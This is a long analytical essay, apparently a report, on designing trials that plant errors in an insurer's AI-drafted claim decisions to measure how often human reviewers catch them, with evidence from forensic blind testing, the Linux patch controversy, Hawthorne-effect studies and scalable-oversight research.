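Adding errors cannot fully make up for a shortage of reviewers. With a correlation of 0.1, the insurer needs at least 29 reviewers per group, however many errors each one sees. That correlation is a guess until the insurer measures it in a pilot, and at 0.2 the trial would need about 1,390 errors per group. If each reviewer used both forms of review, lasting differences between reviewers would cancel out and about 260 errors per form would be enough, provided the change in form affected all reviewers similarly. For that reduction, an insurer with few reviewers might accept the risk that habits carry over from one form to the other.

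### Where the errors should come from

Planted errors must resemble the AI's own, or the trial will measure how well reviewers catch a different kind of error. The squirrels planted in Draft One's police reports are an extreme example of errors unlike the AI's own, but people who invent subtler errors can also misjudge how hard those errors are to spot.

A checklist makes the choice of errors more systematic. For *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, researchers planted ten errors in each of five medical papers by breaking published reporting guidelines, with the original authors' permission. An insurer could work through its claims handbook in the same way and write drafts that misapply an exclusion or exceed a policy limit. This would cover the mistakes the insurer already knows about, but its AI may make other kinds.

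The AI's own mistakes are a better source of errors to plant. The insurer could run the system on old claims that staff decided before the insurer had any AI, and look for drafts that disagree with the original decision. At an error rate of 1%, 42,000 old claims should yield about 420 wrong drafts. But staff make mistakes too. If they decided 2% of the old claims wrongly, about 840 of the roughly 1,260 disagreements would be human errors. Two specialists would therefore have to judge each disagreement independently, without knowing which decision came from the AI, and discard any claims they could not agree on. They would then correct the mistake in each wrong draft to create its twin.

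#### Getting the mix right

As in the paediatric discharge trial, the overall catch rate will depend on the mix of errors. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong amounts, 60% of misapplied exclusions and 30% of omissions. If the insurer plants equal numbers of each, the overall catch rate is 60%. But if half of the AI's natural errors are omissions, 30% are misapplied exclusions and 20% are wrong amounts, reviewers would catch 51% of natural errors. The insurer should report a rate for each kind, then weight the rates by how common each kind is among the AI's natural errors.

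Finding the right weights is difficult because an organisation's records contain mostly errors that someone noticed. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the benchmark of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, considers correcting for this by assuming that if reviewers catch only 10% of some kind of error, there are ten times as many as they found. The correction fails for kinds of error that nobody catches. In the benchmark, the seven errors that every AI system missed were all omissions.

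Omissions are hard to plant and hard to notice. Deleting a sentence can leave a visible gap or a total that no longer adds up, which makes the error too easy to spot. A deletion may also do no harm, in which case the reviewer was right to approve the draft. The insurer can avoid harmless deletions by planting only omissions that change the decision. For example, the file might show that the customer paid extra to cover sports equipment, while the draft refuses a claim for a broken surfboard without mentioning the extra cover. Less serious omissions would need a separate study with looser scoring.

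A modest audit of real claims can test whether the planted errors are realistic. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* shows how to score natural errors. Two expert reviewers assessed 119 real manuscripts on nine aspects of reporting, and the journals' usual peer review matched the experts on an average of 5.03 of the nine. Tossing a coin for each aspect would have matched them on an average of 4.5. An insurer that checked 1,000 real claims this way would expect to find only about ten natural errors, which is too few to estimate a catch rate but enough to reveal a kind of AI mistake that the trial left out.

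### Why one error per claim is enough

Medical journals have used planted errors to test their reviewers since the 1990s. Godlee and colleagues put eight errors into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. A few reviewers commented on four or five, more found one or two, and many found none.

Schroter and colleagues later ran a larger trial at the same journal, with 607 reviewers. They randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and sent everyone the same three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors on the three papers, or 29% to 33%, according to results quoted by the economist Chris Blattman. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, so the averages leave out many people in the trial.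 An insurer has less of this problem because its reviewers must deal with every claim they receive.

These figures probably understate how often reviewers would notice an error if it were the only one in the paper. A reviewer who finds two fatal flaws has enough reason to recommend rejection and may stop looking or not list the rest. The insurer should therefore plant one error per claim, also because it would be unusual for a short claim decision to contain nine unrelated mistakes.

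Detection depended on the kind of error here too. In each paper, more than 60% of reviewers spotted biased randomisation, about twice the average for major errors. A trial that planted only that error would have greatly overestimated how often reviewers catch major errors.

Both trained groups found more major errors than the untrained group, but the advantage had disappeared six months later, according to a summary published by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing. Any benefit from the answer-first form might also fade once its novelty wears off. If the insurer finds a benefit after four weeks, it should plant a second round of errors some months later, before it changes the whole department.

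### Keeping test cases secret in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, has one of the best-documented programmes of hidden tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division, which knows the expected answers, prepares mock cases that go through the normal workflow. By 2018, the division aimed for mock cases to equal 5% of each section's monthly work. The analysts examine evidence rather than AI output, so their results cannot be used as catch rates for AI errors, but the insurer faces many of the same practical problems.

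Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, analysts completed 901 mock cases and recognised 51 of them as mock. In 40 of the 901, firearms examiners knew they were taking part in a special check. Excluding those 40, analysts recognised 5.9% of the mock cases.

| Type of work | Mock cases completed | Recognised as tests | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
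| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| DNA, digital devices, audio and video | 30 | 0 | 0% |

Small details gave the tests away. Some forms had handwriting too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with the wrong hand. One crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed it was a test, although she had never examined it before. In Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), the laboratory's head says his staff are still working out how to make test bullets look as if they have passed through a person and hit a wall.

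An insurer's test claims could have similar faults, such as consecutive claim numbers or a customer with no earlier correspondence. Before the trial, a few reviewers who are not taking part should try to pick out the test claims from a pile that also contains real ones. The claims are ready if these reviewers do no better than chance.

Reviewers may also discuss the claims with each other. In Houston, two drug analysts who worked near each other noticed that they had almost identical results from the same sample, and supervisors now give similar tests to people who sit apart. The insurer should spread the eight copies of each test claim across offices and weeks. The risk of discussion is also a reason to prepare 420 claims rather than show everyone the same 40.

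Houston gives a coffee-shop gift card to an analyst who spots a test and charges a dollar for a wrong guess. In return for the card, the analyst has to explain what gave the test away, which helps the quality staff improve the next one. But Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. An insurer running a trial of a few weeks would do better to ask reviewers at the end which claims they suspected were tests, and compare their guesses about test claims with those about real ones.

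A recognition rate like Houston's would distort the average catch rate only slightly. If reviewers recognised 6% of the planted errors and caught all of those, a measured catch rate of 70% would mean they caught about 68% of the rest. The distortion could be larger if reviewers recognised many tests without admitting it. Recognition can also change how people answer. Undark reports a disputed analysis in which Houston's firearms examiners said "inconclusive" more often when they had recognised a test.

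### Deciding what counts as a catch

A perfect score can depend on how narrowly an organisation defines the task. All 901 mock cases in Houston ended satisfactorily by the laboratory's standards, but in one drug case both the supervisor and the analyst overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work. The result still counted as satisfactory because scoring covered only whether the analyst named the right drug. The laboratory noticed the oversight and added another check.

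The firearms results depend even more on the definition. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 mock cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun had fired them. In the 529 comparisons where the true answer was a match or a non-match, examiners never gave the opposite answer, but they called 225 inconclusive. Their success rate was 100% if inconclusive counts as an acceptable answer, and 57% if only the true answer does.

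Neuman and colleagues argue that "inconclusive" is often the correct reading of a damaged bullet, and they deliberately chose difficult evidence. Their argument is fair, but it makes the true answer a poor standard for those comparisons. A better standard would be independent examiners' decisions, made beforehand, on whether each item has enough detail for a conclusion. Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory did not consistently record which items it expected to be inconclusive.

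The insurer's equivalent of "inconclusive" is referring a claim to a senior colleague. Suppose a reviewer corrects 12 of 20 planted errors, refers three without giving a reason, changes something irrelevant in one and approves four. The catch rate is 60% if only corrections count and 75% if referrals count too. Before the trial starts, the insurer should define a catch as correcting the planted error or identifying it as the reason for a referral, and it should report unexplained referrals separately. It should also record how long each review took and which documents the reviewer opened, because approving a wrong draft without opening the policy is a different problem from reading the policy and misunderstanding it.

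Sometimes the answer key is wrong or incomplete. In Houston, an analyst correctly found methamphetamine in a sample meant to contain only cocaine, which the quality staff had contaminated. In the firearms tests, staff lost the true answer for 12 comparisons because they had not marked the bullets or the invisible ink had rubbed off. When several of the insurer's reviewers reject a supposedly correct draft for the same reason, a specialist who doesn't know the expected answer should recheck it.

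#### Counting false alarms

A higher catch rate alone does not justify the answer-first form. Suppose the form raises the catch rate from 70% to 80% but also raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 18%. The reviewers' sensitivity, *d′*, would be about 1.8 under both forms, so they would object more often without getting better at telling correct drafts from incorrect ones. In 10,000 real claims with an error rate of 1%, they would catch ten more errors and object to 792 more correct drafts.

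The insurer can detect this because half its test claims have correct drafts. With 840 such claims per group and the same correlation as before, it could estimate a false alarm rate of 10% to within about 3.5 points. Houston's toxicology section also includes tests with nothing to find. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that 89 of the section's first 317 mock blood samples contained no alcohol.

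### Planting changes how common errors are

Planting errors in 2% of claims raises the total share of wrong drafts from about 1% to about 3%. People find a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so the trial will probably overstate the normal catch rate.

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much the catch rate depends on the error rate. Suppose a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 catches 70% of errors when 3% of drafts are wrong. If only 1% were wrong and she fully adjusted her threshold to that rate, she would catch only about 49%. Few people adjust that completely, especially if they seldom learn which drafts were wrong, so the real difference is probably smaller. It could still be larger than the trial's margin of error.

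The insurer could measure the effect by giving some reviewers their 20 errors over 16 weeks instead of four. Those reviewers would see planted errors in 0.5% of claims, for a total error rate of about 1.5%. If they caught a smaller share than the four-week reviewers, the insurer should treat the four-week figure as too high, while a similar share would mean that the frequency of planting matters little. The comparison between the two forms of review is more reliable, because planting raises the error rate equally for both groups.

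### Getting every planted error back

Because the test claims are old, no customer is waiting for a decision. The insurer changes the names and dates and removes anything else that could identify the original customer. But if a reviewer approves a test claim, the computer system could still send a payment and a letter, or add a false entry to a fraud database.

The quality team therefore keeps a list, hidden from reviewers, of all test claims. The payment, letter and database systems check this list and don't act on any claim in it. Every evening, someone checks that the number of test claims sent out equals the number returned plus the number still open. If one is missing, the team stops planting claims until they find it.

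The trial needs more than one barrier because it plants 1,680 errors. A barrier that failed once in every 1,000 cases would let through one or two of them. A second, independent barrier with the same failure rate would cut the expected number to less than 0.002. The barriers would not be independent if both relied on the same faulty copy of the list, so the insurer should also give the test customers bank details that cannot receive money.

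Houston also takes care to keep mock evidence out of live records. The quality division uses staff members' fingerprints under false names. It limits the fingerprint tests to property and non-violent crimes because examiners search prints from such cases only in the local database. It also warns the police officer whose name is on a mock request, in case the analyst calls with a question. The insurer would similarly need someone to answer calls to its invented customers.

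After the trial, the insurer should delete the test claims from any data it uses to train its AI or calculate fraud rates. It should also show reviewers the errors they missed. Otherwise, someone who accepted a planted misreading of an exclusion might apply it to real customers' claims.

### The flawed Linux patches

A test can cause serious harm even if no planted error reaches the final product. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on servers and phones worldwide. Experienced developers called maintainers review each patch. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the maintainers four patches as part of a study of whether flawed code could get through review. They did not ask permission or tell the maintainers about the study.

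According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), one of the four patches was valid, and none got past the review stage. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board also found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel, TechRadar reported in *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

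The dispute escalated in April 2021, after the university's researchers sent five more patches. The patches were poor, but the university says the researchers submitted them in good faith. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought they were another experiment. "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on," he wrote, in a message quoted in Dark Reading's *University Suspends Project After Researchers Submitted Vulnerable Linux Patches*. He banned the university from contributing and set out to remove its earlier work. The computer science department suspended the research.

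Maintainers then had to re-examine years of the university's contributions, most of which had nothing to do with the study. Sharma's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that about seven dozen developers reviewed more than 150 patches and that Kroah-Hartman reverted 37. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, the foundation asked the researchers to withdraw their paper and called for future ethics reviews to ensure that people consent to experiments on them.

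With only three flawed patches, the study could not have measured reviewing well enough to justify this burden. Even if maintainers had caught all three, the 95% interval for their catch rate would have run from 44% to 100%.

The University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) explains that the researchers did not ask the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout" for the flawed patches. The researchers also accepted that they should have found a way to consult the community first.

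The problem they describe is real, but others have solved it. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues had agreed to take part, yet none reported recognising a test case. The Houston Forensic Science Center announced in a 2016 press release that its analysts would not know whether they were working on a real case or a test. In both places, people knew that they would be tested but not when. The Minnesota researchers could have sought a similar agreement with the kernel project's leaders, including a way to withdraw each patch and a limit on how much of the maintainers' time could be used.

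Secret tests can also lead reviewers to mistake real errors for tests. After one secret test, an experienced reviewer mistook the patches of April 2021, which were ordinary bad work, for another test. An insurance reviewer could likewise dismiss a serious AI error as probably a test. The insurer should tell reviewers to treat every suspected test as a real claim and report what is wrong with it.

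### Should the insurer test people secretly?

The best argument for hidden tests is that the errors reviewers miss already harm customers. An insurer that tells customers a person checks every decision should know how well that check works. If each test were announced, the trial would measure how well people review when they know they are being tested. Waiting for natural errors instead would take tens of thousands of full checks, and customers would remain exposed to missed errors in the meantime.

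But the insurer deceives its staff each time it presents a test claim as real. The test claims also take time away from real ones. At ten minutes each, 40 test claims take each reviewer almost seven hours, and real customers may wait longer as a result. Staff may reasonably fear that managers will use the results to decide whom to dismiss. The harm to trust can also outlast the trial, as it did in Minnesota.

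A commenter on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), published by LWN, a news site for Linux developers, compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that the commenter's employer regularly sends to staff. Another replied that a senior person will have approved such emails and that employees have probably accepted terms allowing this kind of monitoring. The insurer has this kind of authority over its own claims process, but the university never had it over Linux. Still, an employee who can't refuse without risking her job has not freely consented, so the insurer should not rely on its authority alone.

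The insurer removes much of the deception by telling all reviewers in writing, before the trial, that test claims will appear at some point in the next year, what it will record and who will see the results. Staff representatives can examine the plan and object to it. Reviewers can decline to take part without their managers finding out. The insurer should report how many decline, because they may be worse at catching errors than those who take part. If a university is involved or the insurer plans to publish the results, an independent ethics committee should approve the trial. The notice may make reviewers more careful for a while, but spreading the tests over a long period reduces this effect.

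The insurer should also lower reviewers' targets to allow for the time they spend on test claims, and promise not to discipline anyone over the results. A separate team can hold the individual scores and give managers only group averages. Individual scores would be a poor basis for discipline because, with 20 planted errors, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 70% could easily score anything from 50% to 90%.

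The promise prevents the insurer from using the trial's scores against a reviewer who approves all 20 wrong drafts, even though bad luck is not a credible explanation and customers may be suffering from her mistakes. The insurer can still offer more training to the whole team, and its ordinary supervision may reveal that she never opens the files. If it used the scores against her, her colleagues would have good reason to spend the next trial looking for test claims rather than for errors.

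## How being observed changes reviewing

The insurer has told its reviewers that test claims are coming, and people who expect a test may check more carefully than usual. If they do, the catch rate measured in the trial will be higher than the rate after testing stops. This reaction is called the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago, though the evidence that it happened there is weak.

### The factory lighting experiments

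From 1924 to 1927, engineers at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant varied the electric light in rooms where women assembled telephone parts. In the textbook story, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the women responded to the attention. Nobody had formally analysed the data, and most researchers believed no copy survived. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, report finding the records in archives in Milwaukee and Boston.

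Output rose just as sharply on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same as on Mondays when it changed, because Saturdays were slow. New lighting always started on a Monday, so the rise on those days is weak evidence that the change affected output. Output also fell two summers in a row, and the second fall included two rooms where the experiments had ended a year earlier. The first fall, when the first round of experiments stopped for the summer, is therefore weak evidence that the workers had lost interest.

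Levitt and List found only faint signs of a real effect. Output was 3% to 4% higher while experiments were running than before they began, but this difference disappeared when they compared days within the same month. The workers also responded a little more to electric light, which they knew the engineers controlled, than to daylight. Even so, a typical change in electric light raised output by less than 1%.

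*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) collected 19 studies designed to measure the effect, almost all of them in healthcare. Twelve found at least some evidence of it. The behaviours studied ranged from teenagers' dental hygiene to paramedics' record-keeping, and McCambridge and colleagues concluded that "there is no single Hawthorne effect". Taking part in research can change what people do, but the insurer has no standard figure to subtract from its catch rate to correct for this.

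The effect of being observed can vary widely in size, even within one study. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, a review of ways to assess primary care, describes a study that compared consultations with an observer present to visits from people posing as patients. Observed care scored a median of 16.4 percentage points higher, but its scores on individual quality measures ranged from about 2 points lower to 61 points higher.

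### Hand washing with an auditor in sight

Some of the best workplace measurements come from hospitals, where electronic dispensers can count how often staff clean their hands. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014), Srigley and colleagues used a system that recorded every use of soap or hand rub on two hospital units for eight months and tracked where the hospital's hygiene auditors were. According to EHS Today's *Hand Hygiene Greatly Improves When Auditors Are Present*, the auditors came unannounced but wore white coats. Staff knew the system was collecting data for research, but not what the researchers wanted to find out.

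| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| Out of sight of the auditors at the same time | 1.48 |
| One to five minutes before the auditors arrived | 1.50 |
| Same dispensers in the week before | 1.07 |

The rate was still low minutes before the auditors arrived, so a busy shift is unlikely to explain the rise. The rate rose only in hallways, with no significant change inside patient rooms. The electronic counter was running the whole time, so staff were evidently reacting to the auditor they could see.

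In a later study, *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues also found that the reaction was short-lived. An auditor's presence raised hand cleaning about 2.5-fold in the nearest room, but the effect did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites gaps of 7 to 34 percentage points between the hand-cleaning rates recorded by open and covert observers at other hospitals.

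Some of this should carry over to checking AI output. Hospital staff already know how to clean their hands, so an auditor only has to get them to remember and make the effort. Some steps in reviewing are similar, such as opening the insurance policy or reading a draft to the end. But being observed won't keep a reviewer from misunderstanding an exclusion in the policy. Observation should therefore help most with errors that any careful reader would catch, and least with those that take specialist knowledge.

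Reviewers also differ from nurses in a hallway because they work at a screen and rarely see anyone checking on them. A hidden test may therefore change their behavior less than an observer in a white coat changes a nurse's.

### Observation and judgement

Studies give mixed results on whether people make judgements differently when they know they are being studied. In one trial that McCambridge and colleagues reviewed, review quality did not differ between 149 academic peer reviewers who knew they were in a study and 316 who did not. Obstetricians estimating babies' weights were also about equally accurate whether or not they knew of a study.

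Observation may have made more difference in colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for growths such as adenomas. *Measuring the Observer (Hawthorne) Effect on Adenoma Detection Rates* (Taghiakbari, Coman and colleagues, 2023) reports that doctors found adenomas in 39.4% of patients when a research assistant watched and filmed, and in 28.3% otherwise. The researchers did not randomise which procedures were observed, so differences between patients may explain part of the gap even after statistical adjustment.

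No one appears to have published a similar comparison for people checking a generative model's output. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the empirical research on AI oversight as mostly controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Participants in such studies generally know they are being studied, so there is usually no unobserved group to compare them with.

#### When an evaluator can see who follows the AI

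The closest experiment, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), used a simpler kind of AI. Almog hired 450 freelance workers to categorise blurred images. The workers chose a category, then saw the answer of an AI they knew was right 85% of the time, and could switch to that answer. A human resources specialist scored the workers, and a better score improved their chances of a second job at double the pay. Almog randomised whether the specialist saw only the workers' final accuracy or also how often they switched to the AI's answer.

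| | Switching hidden from the specialist | Switching visible to the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers that were correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also did not get better at choosing when to switch. When Almog simulated the other group cancelling 14% of its switches at random, the loss of accuracy was almost the same as in the group whose switching was visible.

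Most of the extra rejections were probably false alarms. In the group whose switching was hidden, switching raised accuracy by 23.8 percentage points, so at least 78% of the switches (23.8 out of 30.5) must have replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

The workers knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be in the same task with the same AI, but they still behaved as if following the AI would count against them. They may have had good reason, because workers who later rated other workers' records did penalise following the AI. On average, three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

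If an organisation shows managers each reviewer's override rate, reviewers could therefore override the AI more often without getting any better at telling its errors from its correct outputs. Telling reviewers that only accuracy counts may not prevent this.

#### Tennis officials and the challenge system

Being checked can also change which mistakes people make. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied tennis officials before and after players could challenge line calls, starting in 2006. After a challenge, a camera system called Hawk-Eye showed the stadium where the ball had landed. Here a machine was checking people, but any of the officials' calls could be checked, just as any of a reviewer's decisions could be a test.

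With the challenge system in place, officials called more close balls "in". Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it. Overall accuracy within 100 mm of the line did not change significantly.

Almog and colleagues suggest that officials were avoiding the reversals that cause more trouble. A mistaken "out" call stops the rally, so the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point, and players may dispute that decision too. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and the data include only 109 matches from before its adoption. But the pattern remained when the researchers compared the same tournaments under both systems, though the estimates were less precise.

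In signal detection terms, the officials moved their threshold. An insurance reviewer who gets into trouble only for missed errors has a similar reason to start objecting to good drafts.

### Four reactions that a trial can confuse

At least four reactions to being observed could raise the catch rate during a trial, with different effects on false alarms, though people often attribute the whole rise to the Hawthorne effect. The directions in the table are predictions from evidence on other tasks, because no study has separated these reactions in AI review.

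| Reaction | Catch rate during the trial | False alarm rate during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Extra care because someone is watching | Too high | Too low, unless reviewers object in order to look independent |
| Suspicion because reviewers expect errors | Too high | Too high |
| Learning from feedback on planted errors | Increasingly too high, mainly for the kinds of error planted | Too high if reviewers hear only about misses; possibly too low if they also hear about false alarms |
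| Fading attention as the novelty wears off | Too high at first, then closer to normal | Moves back towards normal from whichever side it started |

"Too high" and "too low" here mean compared with ordinary work after the trial.

Measuring false alarms helps distinguish extra care from suspicion. If the catch rate and the false-alarm rate both rise and *d′* stays the same, reviewers have only become more suspicious, but if only the catch rate rises, they are probably checking better.

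Feedback can teach reviewers to spot errors, but it can also change how readily they flag a draft. After a public reversal, the tennis officials leaned towards avoiding the same kind of mistake on their next close calls. If the insurer told reviewers during the trial about each misapplied exclusion they had missed, they might learn how exclusions work, or they might just flag more drafts that mention one. The insurer can avoid this problem by withholding all feedback until the trial ends.

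Attention can fade quickly. In a study of outpatient clinics that McCambridge and colleagues include, patients reported 13% better care when researchers sat in on consultations, but the improvement disappeared after 10 to 15 consultations. A trial that lasts one afternoon could miss this decline. In a trial of several weeks, the average would combine the first few days, when reviewers are more alert, with their more ordinary work afterward, so the insurer should report the catch rate week by week.

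### Measuring the effect instead of assuming it

#### Covert and announced groups

The most direct method is to randomise what reviewers know. All the insurer's reviewers have agreed that tests may appear during the year. When the test weeks begin, the insurer could give everyone the same test claims but remind only a random half that their queue now contains them. The difference between the halves would show the effect of the reminder, but not the effect of the original notice, which everyone received.

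The gap can be large. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes a study by the US Centers for Disease Control in which most clinical laboratories scored perfectly on open tests. The same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower when the tests were disguised as ordinary samples. Closer attention by individual staff explains only part of the difference, because laboratories also gave open tests to their most experienced staff, repeated the analysis or even sent the sample to another laboratory. In the insurer's trial, supervisors must not be able to redirect claims in this way.

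Comparing two groups that both know about a trial will not reveal the effect of being observed. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, describe a trial of posters and pamphlets to encourage flu vaccination. Vaccination rose both with and without the posters. Only public health data from outside the trial, which indicated a fall, led the researchers to suspect that the trial itself had changed behaviour.

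Trials of AI that helps doctors find bowel growths have the same weakness. All the randomised trials in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* were unblinded, so doctors may have searched harder than usual both with and without the AI.

#### Staggered starts and long baselines

The insurer could measure the effect of the original notice by sending it to offices in different months, in random order. Offices still waiting for it would serve as a comparison group, as long as their staff do not hear about the tests from colleagues. Before an office receives the notice, the insurer should not plant errors there, but it can audit real claims and record how reviewers work.

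Those records should go back many months. At Hawthorne, a few days of data around each lighting change would have seemed to confirm the textbook story, and only the longer record showed the Monday and summer patterns in output.

A long follow-up also helps separate the effect of being observed from the effect of training. *Substantial and sustained improvement of serrated polyp detection* reports on doctors who were trained to recognise a type of bowel growth and knew they were in a study. The researchers mentioned the monitoring only at training sessions in 2014 and 2017. They argue that the doctors were unlikely to be thinking about the monitoring over five years of daily work, so training better explains the improvement.

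#### Logs of time and source checks

The insurer's software can record how long a reviewer spends on every claim and whether she opens the policy, without anyone having to establish the right answer. If reviewers open the policy for 40% of claims before the notice and 65% afterwards, they have become more careful, at least for a while.

Logs measure effort, though, and reviewers who put in more effort do not always catch more errors. The freelance workers spent longer on their first answers without improving them. The logging should also stay the same throughout, so that reviewers do not react to a new tracking tool.

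#### Planted and natural errors

Levitt and List's comparison of electric light with daylight suggests another test. The insurer controls the planted errors but not the AI's natural ones. If the notice makes reviewers more careful in general, they should catch more of both. If it only makes them better at recognising tests, the catch rate will rise for planted errors but not for natural ones.

This comparison takes many hours because natural errors are rare. If 1% of drafts are wrong, auditors would need more than 3,000 hours to estimate the natural catch rate even to within 10 percentage points. If the AI is wrong on 5% of some type of claim, checking only that type would cut the work to about 610 hours. The result would apply only to those claims, but it could still show whether the two rates were diverging.

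### Permanent testing as a way to keep reviewers alert

The Hawthorne effect can benefit an organisation that never stops testing. If reviewers stay careful because any claim might be a test, the higher catch rate is their normal rate, and customers gain from it. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* makes this argument for the hidden tests at the Houston crime laboratory, saying it "stands to reason" that analysts work better when any case might be a test. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018) likewise states that projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images makes airport screeners more attentive and motivated.

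The argument is plausible but has little direct evidence. Houston's analysts completed all their mock cases satisfactorily, but there are no comparable results from before the programme to show whether the tests made them more careful. American military drug-testing laboratories have used hidden tests since the 1980s but have not published the results in scientific journals.

The hand-washing studies support only part of the case. Staff washed their hands more often while an auditor was in sight but soon stopped doing so after the auditor left. A hidden test has no visible auditor, so a reviewer who misses a planted error and isn't told gets no reminder that anyone is checking. A permanent programme therefore probably needs regular feedback to keep reviewers alert.

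But reviewers also learn from feedback what the tests look like, so they may learn to spot tests instead of errors. Firearms examiners in a Dutch police laboratory recognised three of 21 hidden tests because each included cartridge cases from more than one gun, which was unusual in a single request. Early in Houston's programme, one analyst spotted several test samples in the same rack because they had similar case numbers and alcohol levels. Making the tests look more like ordinary casework can remove these clues.

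A harder problem is that reviewers may learn which kinds of error the organisation plants. If the insurer keeps planting wrong amounts, its reviewers will check the amounts and may pay less attention to omissions. Even if every test looked real, the programme would then be training reviewers to look for too narrow a range of errors.

The airport evidence suggests that the two skills overlap, since screeners who did well on projected weapons also did better in the covert tests with real items. However, this compares stronger screeners with weaker ones, so it does not show that years of projections made any of them better at finding real weapons.

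On balance, the insurer should respond to the objection by keeping the tests but regularly replacing old test claims with fresh mistakes from its current AI, especially after an update changes the kinds of error the AI makes. It should also include correct drafts in the feedback, so that reviewers hear when they have rejected good work, and keep auditing some real claims. If reviewers catch 85% of planted errors after a year but still only 60% of natural ones, the same as at the start, they have learned the tests and the programme protects customers no better than before.

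## What the evidence means for scalable oversight

A reviewer at the travel insurer can read the policy and work out whether a draft is right. Research on scalable oversight concerns tasks where a reviewer couldn't do this, because the AI knows much more than she does or produces far more than anyone can read. The field trials provide evidence about what the methods proposed for such tasks assume about people, although they did not test the methods themselves.

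### Critique, debate and smaller tasks

In AI-assisted critique, a model lists possible flaws in an output and a person decides which of them are real. Judging whether a flaw is real should be easier than finding it. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each tries to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may learn of a flaw she would have missed alone. As Recchia, Mangat and colleagues explain in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), debate works only if true arguments are generally more persuasive than false ones.

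Other researchers propose breaking a task into parts that a person can check. Nobody can judge a 300-page engineering report in an afternoon, but many people can check one calculation in it. People or models complete the parts, and then a person or, often, another model combines the results.

Researchers test these methods by giving judges questions outside their field, letting them use an AI that knows more than they do, and scoring their answers against those of experts. This is called sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between the judges' and the experts'.

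The strength of the evidence for debate also depends on what it is compared with. Some studies compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. If the researchers assign the model the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes it scores 50%, which is easy to beat. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chooses, so a judge who always believes it scores as well as the model does. According to Recchia and colleagues, debate has beaten consultancy with assigned answers, but they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any method than with open consultancy from a leading model.

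The methods depend on at least four assumptions about people:

| Assumption | Methods that need it |
|---|---|
| Judges do better than they would by simply accepting the AI's answer | All three |
| Help makes the biggest difference when the AI under review is wrong | All three, but especially critique and debate, which exist to expose errors |
| Reviewers' misses are not strongly correlated | Critique and debate, where the critic or opponent may be a copy of the model under review, and any method that relies on a second person |
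| Reviewers stay attentive when errors are rare | Critique and breaking tasks into parts, where most of what a person checks is correct; debate less so, since every debate contains a disagreement |

### Judges who could have deferred

In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelance workers answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually right. Half of them also received guidelines that GPT-4 had written for checking each answer.

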